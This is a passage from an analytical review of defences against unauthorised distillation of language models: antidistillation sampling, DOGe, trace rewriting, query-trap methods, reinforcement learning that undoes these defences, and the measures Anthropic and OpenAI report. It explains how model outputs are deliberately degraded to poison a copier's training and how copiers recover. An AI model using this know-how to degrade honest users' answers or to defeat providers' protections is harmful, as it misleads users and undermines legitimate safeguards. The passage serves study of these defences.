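so λ sets how much divergence from the clean distribution the provider accepts in return for harm to the copy. This protects tokens the model is sure of. To bring a token with probability 0.01 level with one at 0.99, the added terms must differ by 4.6. But it doesn't rule out absurd tokens. One with a clean probability of 0.0001 and an added term of 7 would be drawn about 10% of the time.

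### What readers of the altered text receive

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the served model, Qwen2.5-3B as the surrogate, and Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. The surrogate and the copy therefore came from different model families. They tested the served model and the copy on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. For comparison, they raised the sampling temperature, which also makes text worse for training.

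With antidistillation sampling, the served model could reach 70% accuracy while producing text that made the copy worse than it was before it was trained on that text. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness to the output, had the same effect on the copy only once the served model's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

The sample answers become harder to read as λ rises and accuracy falls. At λ = 0.00248, where the served model scored 82.0%, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet is readable, though it calls her "Stingy Betty", contains a stray "beverage", and starts to subtract 95 from 1000 before correcting the 1000 to 100. At λ = 0.00357, where accuracy was 70.8%, an answer about a painter's sales begins by repeating the word "fiber" and stating that the model's job is to provide XML-RPC requests, but then solves the problem correctly. At λ = 0.0065, where accuracy was 28.4%, most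 of a sample answer is word fragments and repeated Chinese characters.

The accuracy figures also depend on how researchers extract the answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) follows Savani and colleagues in using "answer forcing", which adds a prompt for the final answer after the finished reasoning and lets the model write up to 32 more tokens. A model can give the correct answer this way even if no customer could follow its reasoning. The fall in accuracy would then far understate the loss to a student who wants to learn how to solve the problem or an engineer who has to check the working.

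In an independent test, Javaheri and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off. With a Llama-3.2-3B copy and a different served model, the two weakest settings they tried left the copy's accuracy unchanged. The copy got noticeably worse only when the served model had lost at least 10% of its accuracy (for example, from 80% to 72%). They think a loss that large would already rule out deployment, because customers would move to a competitor.

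### Fine-tuning the output layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the alteration into the model. They fine-tune only the final linear layer, the matrix W, and leave the rest of the network frozen. The training loss has an ordinary part, which rewards correct text, and an adversarial part, which rewards a large KL divergence between the served model's next-token distribution and that of a surrogate. (The printed formula adds the divergence to a loss that training minimises, which would pull the two distributions together. The explanation around it makes clear that the aim is to push them apart.)

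The adversarial part applies only to reasoning tokens. A mask switches it off for the final answer, which the provider recognises from special markers or from phrases such as "The answer is". The training took 100 steps, each on 128 examples. Afterwards, the provider samples as usual, with no extra computation per token, and can switch between a normal and a defensive final layer without reloading the rest of the model.

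The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for the same DeepSeek model that Savani and colleagues defended. Li and colleagues trained the defence only on GSM8K. ARC-Challenge contains science exam questions, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions.

| Benchmark | Served model | Llama-3.2-1B copy | Gemma-3-1B copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
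| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

Another served model, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.1 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, while the Llama copy lost 8.4 to 17.8 points and the Gemma copy lost 15.2 to 23.1.

Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training made the served model's reasoning more robust. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary part of the loss trained the model further on mathematics, the only area where it improved. Comparing DOGe with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the adversarial part of the loss would show how much the defence itself reduces accuracy.

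The size of the harm to the copies is also uncertain, because *DOGe* describes the baseline in one place as a copy trained on the undefended model's answers and in another as the small model before any copying. If the second is right, the copier would have done better not to copy at all. Li and colleagues say the Gemma copy did about five times worse than the baseline on CommonsenseQA. Together with a drop of 39 points, that puts the copy near 10%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The copy probably often failed to produce a usable answer, which a copier would notice and might be able to fix.

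The provider also has little room for error in choosing the adversarial weight. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, the served model was almost unchanged and the protection was modest. The results above used 3 × 10⁻⁵. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the accuracy of both the served model and the copy fell to near zero.

The text can also become harder to read even when the answer still counts as correct, as two examples from Li and colleagues show. In the one they count as a success, the reasoning makes sense but contains many more expressions of doubt and repeated checks than before. In the other, which they describe as a rare failure, the model mixes languages and writes meaningless steps before giving the right answer.

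### Editing the reasoning after the model has written it

Work in 2026 has tried to make the damage less visible. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows antidistillation samples that read normally for a few sentences and then repeat one random character. Its own method, TARS, alters selected sentences, mainly those in which the model backtracks and tries another approach. In a test with the same DeepSeek model and a Llama-3.2-3B copy, altering those sentences lowered the copy's accuracy substantially more than altering the same number of tokens in random sentences. A copy seems to learn backtracking, among other things, from reasoning text, so a provider can harm the copy more with fewer changes by altering those sentences.

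*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes that the provider rewrite the model's reasoning before returning it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, rewriting lowered the copy's accuracy to about 10%, roughly what guessing among ten options would give. Replacing individual tokens was much less effective. The researchers replaced 30 tokens per answer and suspect that was too few, since another of their methods changed over 100 on average in the GSM8K tests.

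These methods edit text after the model has generated it, so they can leave the token probabilities and the final answer unchanged. Honest users who read only the answer are unaffected, but those who rely on the reasoning get a version designed to be poor training data for another model.

A provider can also return the model's text in full and add to it. In *Let Them Steal*, the provider scores each query on its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score is high enough, the provider appends a phrase that mentions an obscure but real concept, such as an obsolete medical theory. A copier whose software picks new questions from earlier answers then asks about these concepts and uses up queries on facts of little use. In tests on medicine, finance and law, this lowered the copy's agreement with the served model by an average of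 6.2%, with no loss of accuracy for honest users. The effect is small compared with DOGe's, and a copier can delay the defence by splitting its queries among many sessions.

### What further training does to the copy

Researchers usually test a copy right after it finishes training on the served model's answers. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a competent copier would then train the copy further with reinforcement learning. The copy attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the copier trains it to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This requires no further queries to the served model.

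They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the served model's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. They then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning. The table shows each copy's average accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after this training. The Qwen2.5-0.5B copy learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter served model, and the Llama-3.2-3B copy from a 7-billion-parameter one.

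| Answers the copy trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before → after | Llama-3.2-3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 → 40.3 | 12.1 → 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 → 40.6 | 18.5 → 27.9 |
| Defended, 10% loss | 34.9 → 40.8 | 17.1 → 22.3 |
| Defended, 30% loss | 30.7 → 41.3 | 14.0 → 21.4 |
| Defended, 86% loss | 13.1 → 34.3 | – |

On Qwen, the two weaker settings left the copy 3.1 and 7.3 points behind a copy of the undefended model, and reinforcement learning then eliminated both gaps. At the strongest setting, reinforcement learning reduced the gap by about three-quarters, from 24.9 points to 6.3.

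This kind of training can work even if the copy succeeds only occasionally. If the copy solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time, and the copier can reinforce that success. If training on the defended answers has made the copy fail every time, the copier has no success to reinforce, which may be why some of the damage from the strongest setting remained.

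But the Qwen result is weaker evidence about the defence than it seems, because copying had added almost nothing for the defence to remove. The network reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 40.6% when it had trained on undefended answers first. Javaheri and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen2.5 models generally ended up at the same level after reinforcement learning, whether or not they had first trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

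The defence worked on Llama, where copying did help. Training on an undefended model's answers raised final accuracy from 24.3% to 27.9%. Copies trained on defended answers finished at 22.3% and 21.4%, below the 24.3% reached without querying the served model, and they fell further behind the copy trained on undefended answers during reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can work in some cases, but add that the copies may have learned from a worse teacher. The title of their paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is therefore too strong for this defence.

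They reach a similar conclusion about showing customers only a summary of a model's hidden reasoning, a common practice that gave little protection in their tests once the copy had further training. But in an internal OpenAI study, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, copies trained on full reasoning kept an advantage over copies trained on summaries in cybersecurity tests, even after reinforcement learning, when they could use a lot of computation for each answer. Whether further training erases a difference between copies thus seems to depend on the task and the model.

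Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to copies with at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematical. They did not test DOGe or the methods that edit finished text. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as in legal advice or essay writing, so a defence might last longer on those tasks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI state they do

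The two companies' published accounts describe measures that restrict access and identify copiers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated from early evidence that new defenses had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company restricted access to its Claude models' reasoning, made it harder to send repeated queries through networks of intermediaries, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the measures will withstand new copying methods.

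Blocking affects some honest users. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of honest requests, fewer than 1,000 in every million would be blocked by mistake. The rest would receive the model's answer unaltered. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer, and that several developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

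OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, lists adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations of coordinated campaigns. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of copying with other providers.

OpenAI's list doesn't mention altering token probabilities, and neither The Straits Times nor Clubic reports that Anthropic does it. OpenAI's list could include it under the broad headings "model training" and "API-level protections". But the measures that the companies describe in detail act on accounts, requests and access to reasoning, so customers still get the model's final answer unaltered unless the companies mistake them for copiers.
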